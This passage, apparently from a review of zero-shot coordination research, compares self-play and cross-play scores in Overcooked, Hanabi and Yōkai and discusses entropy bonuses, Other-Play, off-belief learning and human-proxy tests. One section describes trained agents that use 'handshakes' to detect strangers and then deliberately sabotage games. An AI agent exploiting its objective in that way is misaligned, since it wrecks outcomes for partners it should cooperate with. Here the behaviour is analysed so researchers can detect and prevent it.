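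3. They repeated both steps ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same as for ordinary self-play.

Agents from different runs were paired only to generate the starting states and never learned from playing together. The experiment used ten runs of each kind and 500 games for each pairing. The published scores are rounded, so a gap calculated from them can be off by one.

| Kitchen | Ordinary SP | Ordinary XP | Gap | Wider-start SP | Wider-start XP | Gap |
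|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap before the new training. In the other three, no pair failed completely after it, though some ordinary pairs had failed completely in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the gap in Overcooked. That is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap fell by 87%, but less so for Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, where the gap fell by only 58% and 40%. Part of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring may come from uneven ability, since some of the retrained teams found a faster strategy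 worth about 300 points and others did not.

Besides changing the range of situations, the experiment made the ten runs less independent, because they all drew on the same saved states. If most of the saved kitchens had plates on the same counter, every run might learn to use that counter, and this shared habit would make the runs more compatible. Giving each run starting states from a separate group of partners would rule this out.

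Individual games, however, support the main conclusion. Gessler and colleagues played with published Overcooked agents and found that leaving plates on several counters stopped some of them from making progress. These agents stood in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. They still had every skill they needed to make soup, and the players had exchanged no signals that could be misread.

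### A kitchen that needs signals

The original Overcooked shows both cooks everything, so they have little need for codes. Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to change that. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, and in the new layouts only one of them can see which recipe to make. In their tests, a correct dish earned 20 points and a wrong one cost 20. The layouts differ in how the cooks can share the recipe:

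- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can pay to press a button that displays the recipe, as Alice can pay to show the pet.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and can work out a code as they play.
- In Demo Cook, the partner has only the informed cook's choice of ingredients to go by.

Gessler and colleagues compared ordinary self-play, training from a wider range of starting states, and Other-Play, which in this study shuffled the ingredients. Each entry below gives the self-play score and then the cross-play score, for the simple layout of each kind and for the larger Grounded Coordination kitchen.

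| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Wider starting states | Other-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 |

Cross-play scores stayed below zero in three of these layouts even when agents trained from a wider range of starting states. Gessler and colleagues take this as evidence that the new kitchens pose a real coordination problem. In the simple Demo Cook layout, though, the same training more than halved the gap, so much of the loss there probably came from unfamiliar situations.

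The retraining test is also weaker in a game with hidden information. The OvercookedV2 agents' memory is blank at the start of each game, so starting from a saved state gives them practice with an unfamiliar kitchen but not with the moves that led to it. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from unfamiliar sequences of moves.

Recordings of the games provide more direct evidence of conventions. Self-play agents signalled the recipe to each other, for example by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. They stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish when paired with agents from other runs. An agent that repeatedly delivers the wrong dish can cook and serve, but it misinterprets its partner's signals.

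### Agents that sabotage strangers

Some researchers want incompatible agents. An agent that has practised with many conventions should cope better with a new partner, so they train a pool of joint policies that each score well alone and badly with the others. In the basic version that Sarkar and colleagues describe, a new joint policy $\pi_n$ maximises

$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha \max_{\pi^* \in D} J(\pi_n, \pi^*)$$

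where $D$ is the pool so far and $\alpha$ sets how much the cross-play score counts. This training treats a low cross-play score as proof of a different convention, and agents can achieve the low score without having one.

Sarkar and colleagues use the term "handshake" for a signal that an agent uses to test whether it is playing with its training partner. In Overcooked, for example, one cook starts the game by putting a plate in an odd place. Its training partner picks the plate up, while an unfamiliar partner keeps fetching onions. If the plate is still there a moment later, the first cook ruins the game. Two teams could therefore have a very low cross-play score even if they cook in exactly the same way after their handshakes. Sarkar and colleagues report that Cui, Lupu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023), found the same behaviour in Hanabi, where agents deliberately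 played unplayable cards to end the game quickly.

Cui, Lupu and colleagues' solution relies on Hanabi's hidden cards. During training, they replace the game's real history with an invented one that fits what the agent saw, so the agent can't tell from its observations whether it is playing with its own partner. This doesn't work in the original Overcooked, where nothing is hidden. Sarkar and colleagues instead start some training games with a mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then switch to ordinary self-play at a random moment without telling the agents. An agent that starts to sabotage after a failed handshake then loses points in self-play.

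Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that both of these methods can still produce sabotage. To prevent this, the researchers require every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. In their example, one action loses the team a point whatever the partner does, so it is never a best response and the rule excludes it. The rule still allows an action that works with one sensible partner and fails with another, which is how real conventions conflict.

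The first thing to check in a finished matrix is whether training rewarded low cross-play scores. If it did, a large gap is not evidence of conventions until the tester has ruled out sabotage. One way to do this, based on Sarkar and colleagues' mixed games, is to start an agent with a stranger and replace the stranger with the agent's own partner partway through. If the team quickly recovers, the stranger's conventions were probably the problem. If it doesn't, the agent may be confused or sabotaging the game, and the tester should be able to tell which from the records. A confused agent tends to stall or repeat itself, while a saboteur in Hanabi plays cards even when the information it has shows that they will lose the team a life.

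## Why a small gap does not prove that conventions are absent

Agents can depend on arbitrary conventions even when their matrix has no gap. Cross-play reveals an agent's conventions only if its partners have different ones, and agents from the same training program can end up with the same conventions for many reasons.

A gap near zero can also mean that the agents are bad at the game, as with the first agents in the training scheme that Hu and colleagues abandoned. They also tried a variant called k-level reasoning, in which each new agent learns to play only with its immediate predecessor. Its level-2 agents scored 0.54 in self-play and 0.50 in cross-play. By level 9 the scores were 10.26 and 6.87, so a clear gap opened only after the agents had learned enough for their strategies to conflict.

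A gap of zero is easier to misread when the scores are middling. Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents in four runs with an entropy bonus of 0.10 and a $\lambda$ of 1.00, and the agents scored 10.07 both with their own partners and with agents from the other runs. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, both scores were 14.99. The gap is zero in both cases, but the same method reaches 24.32 in cross-play with $\lambda$ at 0.80. A team that builds all five stacks up to the 2s earns 10 points, and one that builds them up to the 3s earns 15, so the agents may have learned only the easy part of the game. A tester who reports a gap of zero should therefore also give both scores and the best score known for the game.

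### Runs that share a recipe

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Robots trained by self-play settle on left or right at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. Suppose the training program breaks ties by choosing the first action on its list, which is "left". Every robot in the pool then swerves left, so the gap disappears even though the choice is as arbitrary as before. A robot from a second manufacturer, whose list begins with "right", would crash into these robots every time.

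Relabelling would detect this case, because left and right are interchangeable and the team's Other-Play value would be low. It would miss the code that one of Hu and colleagues' SAD + OP agents used, in which any colour hint meant "play your fifth card". If all 12 models had learned that code, the self-play score, the cross-play score and the Other-Play value could all have been high and equal. To find the code, the tester would have had to study how the agents respond to hints or pair them with agents trained with another algorithm.

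A convention can also have little effect on scores because agents rarely use it. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four Hanabi agents, and each agent learned by playing with the others in its population. Agents averaged about 23.5 within their own population and about 20.1 with the other one. The cross-play score is respectable, although the two populations had more similar settings than the 12 models in the main test. But the tables of replies showed that the populations used colour hints in very different ways, and that both treated some colours differently from others. The scores stayed high because the agents rarely gave colour hints. A partner who gives them often would encounter this conflict much more often, and Hu and colleagues found these agents hard to play with.

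### Several best answers to Other-Play

Other-Play trains agents not to rely on labels, and Hu and colleagues argued that it is the best rule designers could agree on if they cannot share labels. Treutlein and colleagues found that the proof relies on an unstated assumption that Other-Play has only one best solution. They formalized the problem as the label-free coordination game. Each designer receives a copy of the same game with randomly chosen labels, trains a joint policy on it and keeps one agent. These agents then play the original game together. The goal is to find the learning algorithm with the highest expected score when every designer uses it.

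Their counterexample has two players, two levers and two rounds. In each round the players score 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

Without shared labels, the first round is a coin toss worth 0 on average. If the players happen to match, they have something to coordinate on, and they can score 1 in the second round by both repeating their move or by both switching. If they fail to match, one of them should switch and the other should stay. Nothing in the game tells them who should do which, so they choose at random and again average 0. Both policies are therefore worth

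$$0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.5$$

Treutlein and colleagues prove that both are optimal under Other-Play. But an agent that repeats and an agent that switches will always fail to match in the second round after matching in the first, so together they average −0.5. In a large pool, the payoffs give these scores:

| What the runs learn | Self-play | Other-Play value | Cross-play | Gap |
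|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half repeat, half switch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All repeat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All switch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The symmetry loss is zero in all three pools, so relabelling cannot distinguish them. Cross-play reveals the problem in the mixed pool, but the other two pools get perfect results, even though an agent from one would do badly with an agent from the other.

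Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may cause the gap of more than 8 points between the self-play and cross-play scores of SAD + OP, and that better optimisation might not remove the gap. They did not test this in Hanabi. The explanation would fit the near-perfect scores among the models with the simplest network in Hu and colleagues' matrix. Training may reach fewer different solutions when the network is simple. If so, the shared network design helped the runs agree.

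### Closing the gap with an arbitrary rule

If the designers can agree on a way to choose between the best solutions, the gap disappears. Treutlein and colleagues' method, Other-Play with tie-breaking, works as follows:

1. Each designer trains several joint policies with Other-Play.
2. A program records games played by each policy and rewrites the records so that labels don't matter, numbering states, actions and observations by the order in which they first appear.
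3. A neural network with fixed random weights, the same for every designer, turns each record into a number.
4. The program averages these numbers for each policy, over random relabellings and exchanges of the players' roles, and the designer keeps the policy with the highest average.

The network has learned nothing about the game and only gives everyone the same arbitrary way to break ties. Treutlein and colleagues prove that, with a suitable tie-breaking function, this method is optimal in the label-free game, and that its expected score equals the highest Other-Play value any joint policy can reach.

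The researchers tested the tie-break by training 320 policies and dividing them into ten groups of 32, each representing one designer. The tie-break chose one policy from each group, and the ten chosen policies played 2,048 games per pairing. The researchers repeated this with 20 different sets of random weights. In the two-lever game, ordinary Other-Play produced incompatible policies, but the policies chosen by the tie-break appeared compatible, and their average cross-play score came close to the theoretical maximum.

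A second game in the same paper gives a stronger reason to distrust a high cross-play score. It adds a third round in which only the first player has a task, worth 1 point, so the players are no longer interchangeable. After a mismatch in the first round, they can now follow a rule such as "the first player switches" and always match in the second. By the game's payoffs, players who do this earn 2 points on average, while players who repeat after a match and choose at random after a mismatch earn 1.5.

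Treutlein and colleagues consider the random choice more sensible, because nothing about a task in round three gives one player more reason than another to switch in round two. But neither Other-Play nor any optimal algorithm for the label-free game will learn to choose randomly, because doing so scores lower. Here the arbitrary rule gets the higher cross-play score, if everyone in the pool follows it.

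They conclude that the usual definition of zero-shot coordination allows too much, and that designers should be free to share high-level ideas about learning but not random seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and some tie-breaks are easier to defend than others. For example, a preference for simple policies would favour repeating a successful move over switching.

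Most published matrices break this stricter rule, since their runs share code and settings. Wolski and colleagues came closer to meeting it with their 11 competent versions of Other-Play, and found almost no extra loss from mixing them. That makes it less likely that the details they varied acted as hidden tie-breaks in Yōkai, but all the versions came from one team.

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning is meant to leave designers no choice. A level-1 agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they were random. At each later level, an agent interprets them as if an agent one level below had chosen them. Every agent assumes that both players will follow its own level's policy from now on. Ruhdorfer and colleagues note that the theory gives exactly one policy for each level once the starting policy is fixed.

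The cat/dog game shows how this prevents a code from forming. If Alice's choice of light is random, the light contains no information about the pet. Bob would average 0 by guessing and get 1 by declining, so he declines. Alice can then do better only by showing him the pet. By the same reasoning, a level-1 agent in Hanabi takes a hint to mean only what it literally states. Higher-level agents can infer more from a hint, but only what follows from how the level below would have used it.

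In practice, a neural network has to estimate the hidden cards under this assumption, and training continues from a deal sampled from its estimate. Cui, Hu and colleagues point out in *Off-Team Learning* that this network faces situations unlike those it learned from, so real runs can differ from what the theory predicts.

The gap between self-play and cross-play is small in Hanabi. In Forkel and colleagues' version, the agents scored 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play with two players, and 24.48 and 24.47 with three. But the theory guarantees agreement only among designers who use the same starting policy and stop at the same level. In Lucas and Allen's test, off-belief agents averaged only 5.2 with agents from other algorithms, so following one well-defined line of reasoning did not enable them to play well with agents that follow another.

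### The entropy theorem

Forkel and colleagues found that a much simpler change can also make runs agree. Their theorem concerns a learner that stores a separate number $\theta(a \mid h)$ for every action $a$ after every possible history $h$. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these numbers into action probabilities. Learning moves the numbers in the direction

$$g_\alpha(\theta) = \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \mathrm{Ent}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_t)\big)\Big]$$

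The first term raises the expected score, and the second makes the players' choices more random. Here $\mathrm{Ent}$ is the entropy of the action probabilities after history $\tau_t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the size of the entropy bonus.

The theorem states that every game with finitely many states, actions and steps has a threshold for $\alpha$. Above it, learning has exactly one resting point, reaches it from any starting point, and ends with a joint policy that breaks none of the game's symmetries. The argument has three parts:

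1. With a very large bonus, the second term dominates. Completely random play is the only policy at which that term is zero, so learning has a single resting point close to random play.
2. Applying a symmetry to a resting point gives another resting point, because the relabelled game is the same game.
3. Since there is only one resting point, relabelling must leave it unchanged.

A policy close to random play sounds useless, but at the resting point the learner's numbers satisfy

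$$\theta(a \mid h) = \frac{Q(a \mid h)}{\alpha} + \text{a constant that depends only on } h$$

where $Q(a \mid h)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$. A larger bonus makes the probabilities more equal, but the action with the highest expected reward still has the highest probability. Greedy play picks out that action, which is why agents that behave almost randomly in training can play well afterwards.

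Forkel and colleagues later withdrew the part of the theorem that covered learning in separate steps from noisy estimates, as real programs do, because they found a mistake in its proof. They have not repaired the proof, though they still believe the claim. The theorem now applies only to exact, continuous learning on a complete table, while a Hanabi agent learns in noisy steps and uses a neural network. The Hanabi results therefore have to be judged without support from the theorem.

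The theorem also depends on the form of the entropy bonus. The bonus in the formula rewards randomness in each decision, but not reaching situations where later decisions can be more random. Another common form rewards both, and the theorem does not hold for it. Forkel and colleagues show this by adding a second round to the three-action game, open only to teams that scored 2 in the first. The second round offers ten actions that all give no reward, so its only value is the chance to act randomly. The other form of bonus therefore rewards the agents for reaching this round, which they do by agreeing on action 1 or on action 2. Raising that bonus strengthens the incentive to break the symmetry.

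### A larger bonus in Hanabi

Forkel and colleagues trained IPPO agents with memory in Hanabi, using either a small or a large bonus, and had them play greedily. They used five runs for each five-player setting and four for each of the others.

| Players | Entropy bonus | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 9.06 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 21.19 |
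| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.77 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 | 2.05 |

With four players, increasing the bonus lowered the self-play score by a quarter of a point and raised the cross-play score from almost zero to 24.10. A network that processes public and private information separately did slightly better. Its cross-play scores were 24.46, 24.55, 24.30 and 23.59 for two, three, four and five players. The best earlier published score for three players was 23.02.

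The two-player effect is the least certain. An appendix to the paper reports a different cross-play score, 22.78, for the same bonus of 0.01, also from four runs and apparently with the same settings. The self-play scores also differ (24.18 and 24.51), which suggests that the two sets of runs may differ by more than chance. If 22.78 is closer to the truth, the larger bonus improved two-player cross-play by less than 2 points instead of 9. A discrepancy of this size is much too small to explain the gaps of more than 20 points in the larger teams.

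It is also unclear how the bonus closes the gap. It discourages agents from breaking symmetries, as the theorem predicts, but it also makes them act more randomly in training, which exposes them to more unusual situations. Gessler and colleagues found that wider experience alone reduces the gap in Overcooked. A tester could separate the two effects in Hanabi by relabelling the colours for agents trained with a small bonus and measuring how much of the gap comes from broken symmetries.

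### The gap belongs to the training recipe

Before these results, a reader could reasonably have concluded that IPPO produces incompatible agents in Hanabi, or that Hanabi cannot be played with strangers without a specialised method. Both conclusions rested on recipes with a small bonus. The appendix also varies $\lambda$, which sets how far IPPO relies on its own predictions of future reward. Each cell gives the self-play score and then the cross-play score for two players:

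| $\lambda$ | Bonus of 0.01 | Bonus of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24.43 / 5.58 | 24.16 / 22.13 |
| 0.80 | 24.41 / 14.36 | 24.35 / 24.32 |
| 0.90 | 24.18 / 22.78 | 24.14 / 24.13 |
| 0.95 | 24.16 / 22.59 | 14.99 / 14.99 |
| 1.00 | 23.52 / 23.14 | 10.07 / 10.07 |

The game and the named algorithm are the same in every cell, yet the gap ranges from zero to nearly 19 points. The cross-play scores of 5.58 and 14.36 have published errors of 8.1 and 6.5 points, so their exact values are unreliable. The effect of the larger bonus also depends on $\lambda$. At 0.50 it removes most of the gap, while at 1.00 it removes a gap of only 0.38 and cuts the agents' score by more than half.

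A result such as "IPPO has a gap of 9 in Hanabi" is therefore incomplete. To compare it with other results, readers also need to know the bonus, $\lambda$, the network and whether play was sampled or greedy. If researchers tune a new algorithm on cross-play but run an older one with settings chosen for self-play, part of the improvement may come from the tuning. Forkel and colleagues note that the earlier Overcooked studies they knew of used bonuses of at most 0.1, and sometimes as low as 0.005. In their own Overcooked tests, greedy cross-play scores sometimes kept improving up to a bonus of 0.50.

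### Agreement on a poor solution

Large bonuses can also make every run agree on the wrong thing. Forkel and colleagues give another game with one round and three actions:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Actions 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so two strangers do best by both choosing action 3, which earns 2. With a large bonus, each agent trains with a partner that chooses all three actions about equally often. Against such a partner, actions 1 and 2 earn about 1 each on average, and action 3 earns about 0.67. The agents therefore learn to prefer actions 1 and 2 equally, and when they play greedily, each picks one of the two at random. They match half the time and score 1.5 on average.

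Self-play and cross-play scores are both 1.5, so the gap is zero, and no agent has broken a symmetry. But a newcomer who works out that action 3 is the sensible choice will score 0 with these agents every time. The agreement between the agents is also fragile, because a trained network almost never gives two actions exactly the same probability. If a tiny difference decides the greedy choice, runs may break the symmetry.

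An agent trained with a large bonus learns the best response to an unreliable partner. When showing the pet in the cat/dog game deducts 8 points, always showing it would still earn 2. Agents trained with a bonus above the threshold instead end the game for 1 point, because Alice cannot rely on Bob to guess correctly after she shows him the pet.

Something similar may happen in Yōkai, where most of the available points come from stopping early and a mistake forfeits them. In Forkel and colleagues' tests on the small version of the game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively, and their scores stayed low even with greedy play. Choosing agents by the gap alone would have selected the worst ones in the experiment. The researchers acknowledge that other settings might work better.

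Ruhdorfer and colleagues also measure how often a team stops early and wins, to tell cautious agents from well-coordinated ones. Long games suggest that players are too cautious, and short games that end in failure suggest guessing. They compared high-entropy IPPO, Other-Play and off-belief learning in Yōkai. All three had persistent gaps, and agents were worse at judging when to stop if their partner came from another run. The methods also ranked in the opposite order from Hanabi.

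Parts of each method that work in Hanabi are harder to apply in Yōkai. Hints must be true in Hanabi but can be false in Yōkai, so off-belief learning has less reliable evidence for estimating the hidden cards. For Other-Play, Ruhdorfer and colleagues shuffled the colours and rotated the board. They did not try to list every symmetry (mirroring the board also leaves the rules unchanged, for example), and they found that some symmetry-breaking remained. The comparison covers one small version of Yōkai, and further tuning could change the ranking of the methods again. Even so, a method that closes the gap in Hanabi needs a new cross-play test in each new game.

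## Whether cross-play predicts scores with human partners

Hu and colleagues called high cross-play a necessary condition for playing well with people. This does not mean that agents with a high score will play well with people, or that the method with the higher score produces the better partner, though readers may easily assume either. Different results would refute each of these claims.

| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
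|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Only methods with high cross-play do well with people | A method with low cross-play that does well with people |
| Sufficient | Every method with high cross-play does well with people | A method with high cross-play that does badly with people |
| Ranking | Of two methods, the one with higher cross-play also scores higher with people | Two methods that swap places when people replace the agents |

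If ten methods all scored badly with human partners, but in the same order as in cross-play, cross-play would correctly predict which methods do better with people. A high cross-play score still wouldn't be enough for a method to do well with them.

To test whether a high cross-play score is necessary for playing well with people, researchers have to pair people with agents that scored badly in cross-play. They seldom do, because such agents already look like failures. To test whether a high score is sufficient, they need to define "high" and "well", preferably before the trial. Testing whether cross-play ranks methods in the same order as scores with people takes the most data. Two methods will come out in the same order half the time by chance, three methods one time in six, and five methods one time in 120. Researchers should also test several agents from each method, since a cross-play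 score describes a method and each person plays with one particular agent.

### Twenty players and two bots

In 2020 Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with each of two bots, in random order, and was told nothing about either. One bot came from SAD + AUX + OP, the method with the highest cross-play in the researchers' matrix. The other was a self-play bot from the original release of SAD. Some decks are much harder than others, so the researchers used each deck once with each bot, with a different person each time.

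| | Other-Play bot | Self-play bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games lost through three mistakes | 45% | 85% |
| Cross-play score | 22.07 (average for its method) | 20.99 (this bot) |

The Other-Play bot won on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three. If both bots were equally likely to win, it would win at least 15 of the 18 untied decks only 0.4% of the time, so it was almost certainly the better partner for these players. Both bots' averages are inflated because teams kept their points in lost games. If those games had been scored as 0, the averages would have been at most 13.75 and 3.75.

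Hu and colleagues chose both bots based on their cross-play scores. The self-play bot's partners differed from it only in seed. The researchers did not publish the Other-Play bot's own cross-play score, and the 22.07 for its method is an average over agents that also differed in network design. The two cross-play figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but they are only about a point apart, while the bots' scores with people differ by 6.6 points. A tester who instead compared the methods in Hu and colleagues' matrix, where plain SAD averaged 2.52, would have expected a difference of almost 20 points, so neither comparison predicts the size of the difference with people.

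The self-play bot is also evidence that a high score with agents from the same code and network does very little to ensure a high score with people. It lost three points when its partner came from another seed and almost 15 when its partner was a person.

Two bots are too few to establish a ranking, however clear the difference between them. A trial of this size also would not distinguish methods with similar scores. The published standard errors imply that single-game scores had a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. With that much variation and without paired decks, each bot would need about 230 games for a one-point difference to equal two standard errors.

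### A partner that imitates people

Trials of that size are expensive, so researchers often replace the people with a human proxy, an agent trained on records of human play. The simplest kind uses behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict a player's move from what the player saw. Cui and colleagues trained one called Clone Bot on 208,974 Hanabi games from the website Board Game Arena. Their paper and *Off-Belief Learning* report both cross-play scores and scores with Clone Bot for nine sets of agents, a much better test of the ranking claim than two bots.

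| Method | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| K-level reasoning, one level at a time | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning, all levels at once | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| K-level reasoning with a final best response | 23.29 | 16.59 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
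| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Every row averages five training runs except SAD's, which uses the 12 agents from the 2020 matrix.

The two orders are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). Using the 16.00 that Cui and colleagues report for level 4 of off-belief learning lowers the correlation to 0.83. But the table has fewer independent comparisons than rows, because four rows are levels of one method and three are variants of another.

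Cross-play scores predict the order of the methods' scores with Clone Bot better than they predict the size of those scores. The linear correlation is 0.90 with SAD included and 0.50 without it, so cross-play mostly separates SAD, which fails with every partner, from the other methods. The seven methods that score above 20 in cross-play score between 8.55 and 16.76 with Clone Bot.

Other-Play accounts for most of that spread. It scores 4.6 points more than the first kind of k-level reasoning in cross-play, but 4.5 points less with Clone Bot. *Off-Belief Learning* suggests that this is because Other-Play runs in Hanabi consistently learn to tell the partner to play a card by hinting its rank. They score 22.81 with an Other-Play agent that has this habit, but only 4.05 with an agent pushed towards colour hints early in its training. Off-belief agents from the later levels rely on colour and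 rank about equally, as people do. Other-Play's high cross-play score therefore comes partly from a habit that its runs share and that many people lack.

Clone Bot plays poorly compared with the people it imitates, which limits what we can conclude from the last column. A clone learns only from positions that people reached, so one odd move can lead to a position unlike any in its training data. It plays badly there, which makes the next position even more unusual.

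### The 2025 challenge

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stronger proxies and opened them to other researchers for testing. The data were 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website whose players follow a written collection of strategies called the H-Group conventions. The researchers made two proxies for each team size:

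1. They trained a clone on the human games, shuffling the colours at random so that it would treat them alike.
2. They let the clone play with itself and improve by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from the original clone.

The quantity that the second step minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPPO}} + w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}\big)$$

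where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPPO}}$ is the usual loss for independent PPO and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the proxy's action probabilities are from the clone's. The weight $w$ was between 0.1 and 0.3.

The second step made the agents far more reliable. The two-player clones scored 0 in 11% and 18% of games with themselves, while the finished proxies did so in at most 0.1%. The penalty was needed to keep them human-like. In a separate experiment, the clone predicted 67% of human moves in unseen games, an agent trained with the penalty at $w = 0.2$ predicted 63%, and one trained without it predicted 33%. The agent without the penalty had started from human play but moved to its own conventions, and it still scored well with itself but badly with the clone.

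Dizdarević and colleagues compared the finished proxies with the human records. In two-player games, each proxy's most likely move matched the human's 63% of the time, and the human's move was among its four most likely moves 95% of the time. The proxies gave hints roughly as often as people did and had roughly as much information about the cards they played. The researchers also checked one game move by move and found that 88% of the moves followed the conventions.

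Researchers who enter the challenge register in advance and get 1,000 games for each team size through a web interface. They never receive the proxies themselves, so they cannot train against them. The first results were as follows, with lost games scored as 0:

| Method | Two players, mean | Median | Three players, mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
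| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Clone improved as above | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| IPPO | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| The human proxies | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

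The clones here, and the methods built on them, used only the small public sample of human games. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a varied pool of self-play partners. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, received each position in words and played 100 games per setting.

Off-belief learning came first in the two-player test without using any human data. The order in the middle of the table is less clear. Fictitious co-play has a mean score 0.10 higher than Other-Play's but a median 3 lower, because Other-Play teams lost more games outright but scored higher in the games they survived. A ranking can therefore depend on how the tester treats lost games. It can also depend on team size, since the improved clone is behind Other-Play with two players and ahead of it with three. The three-player figures include teams with two copies of the entrant and one proxy, so they partly measure how well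 an agent plays with itself.

### How the challenge compares with cross-play

Dizdarević and colleagues did not report cross-play between runs of these methods, but other papers give it for three of them.

| Method | Cross-play in other papers | With the 2025 proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 21.04 |
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 13.91 |
| IPPO, entropy bonus 0.01 | 15.45 | 10.16 |

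The three methods rank in the same order in both columns, which is weak support for the ranking claim, since they would agree by chance one time in six. Only the off-belief agent came from the same released set as the agents behind its cross-play score. The challenge's Other-Play and IPPO agents had no memory of earlier turns, but the networks behind their cross-play scores did. IPPO's cross-play score, from Forkel and colleagues, comes from only four runs.

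The score gaps between the methods are more informative than their ranking. Off-belief learning leads Other-Play by 2 points in cross-play but by 7 with the human proxies. The gap was also much larger with Clone Bot than in cross-play, although Clone Bot imitates players from a different website. Results with two independent proxies thus indicate that a cross-play score above 20 does not ensure a high score with human-like partners in Hanabi.

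The results fit the rough rule that a method must avoid very low cross-play to score well with people, since no method in either comparison combined very low cross-play with a good score beside a human proxy. The best response to a clone of human players might be an exception, because it came second in the challenge and its cross-play is unknown. However, separate runs of it would probably agree fairly well if they all trained with a clone of the same people.

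A stronger test of the ranking claim would use the IPPO agents that Forkel and colleagues trained with a larger entropy bonus. These agents score 24.45 in cross-play, above every version of off-belief learning. If cross-play ranks even the highest-scoring methods correctly, they should also score above 21.04 with the 2025 proxies.

### What the proxies leave out

Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need the most direct test, which is having people play with them. The checks so far compare the proxies with records of human games and with clones of the same players. Good results show that reinforcement learning did not erase the human conventions, but they reveal little about how people behave when a partner ignores those conventions, because both players in the recorded games knew them.

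Predicting human moves is also a different skill from playing well with people. The small-sample clone predicted moves in held-out human games better than any other entrant, but it scored 2.12 with the proxies. The best response to that clone scored 19.41 despite being one of the worst predictors. A proxy's accuracy on recorded games is therefore only partial evidence that it will respond to a new partner as a person would.

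The players in the records are also not typical. Their two-player games averaged 23.09 points, while the board game club averaged 15.75 with the better of Hu and colleagues' bots. The records also appear to omit lost games, since the lowest two-player score is 1. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the H-Group conventions are a collection of techniques that players mix according to their strength, so the data contain varied styles. That is a fair point about the data, but each team size has only two proxies, and the two play well together, so they probably represent one broad way of playing.

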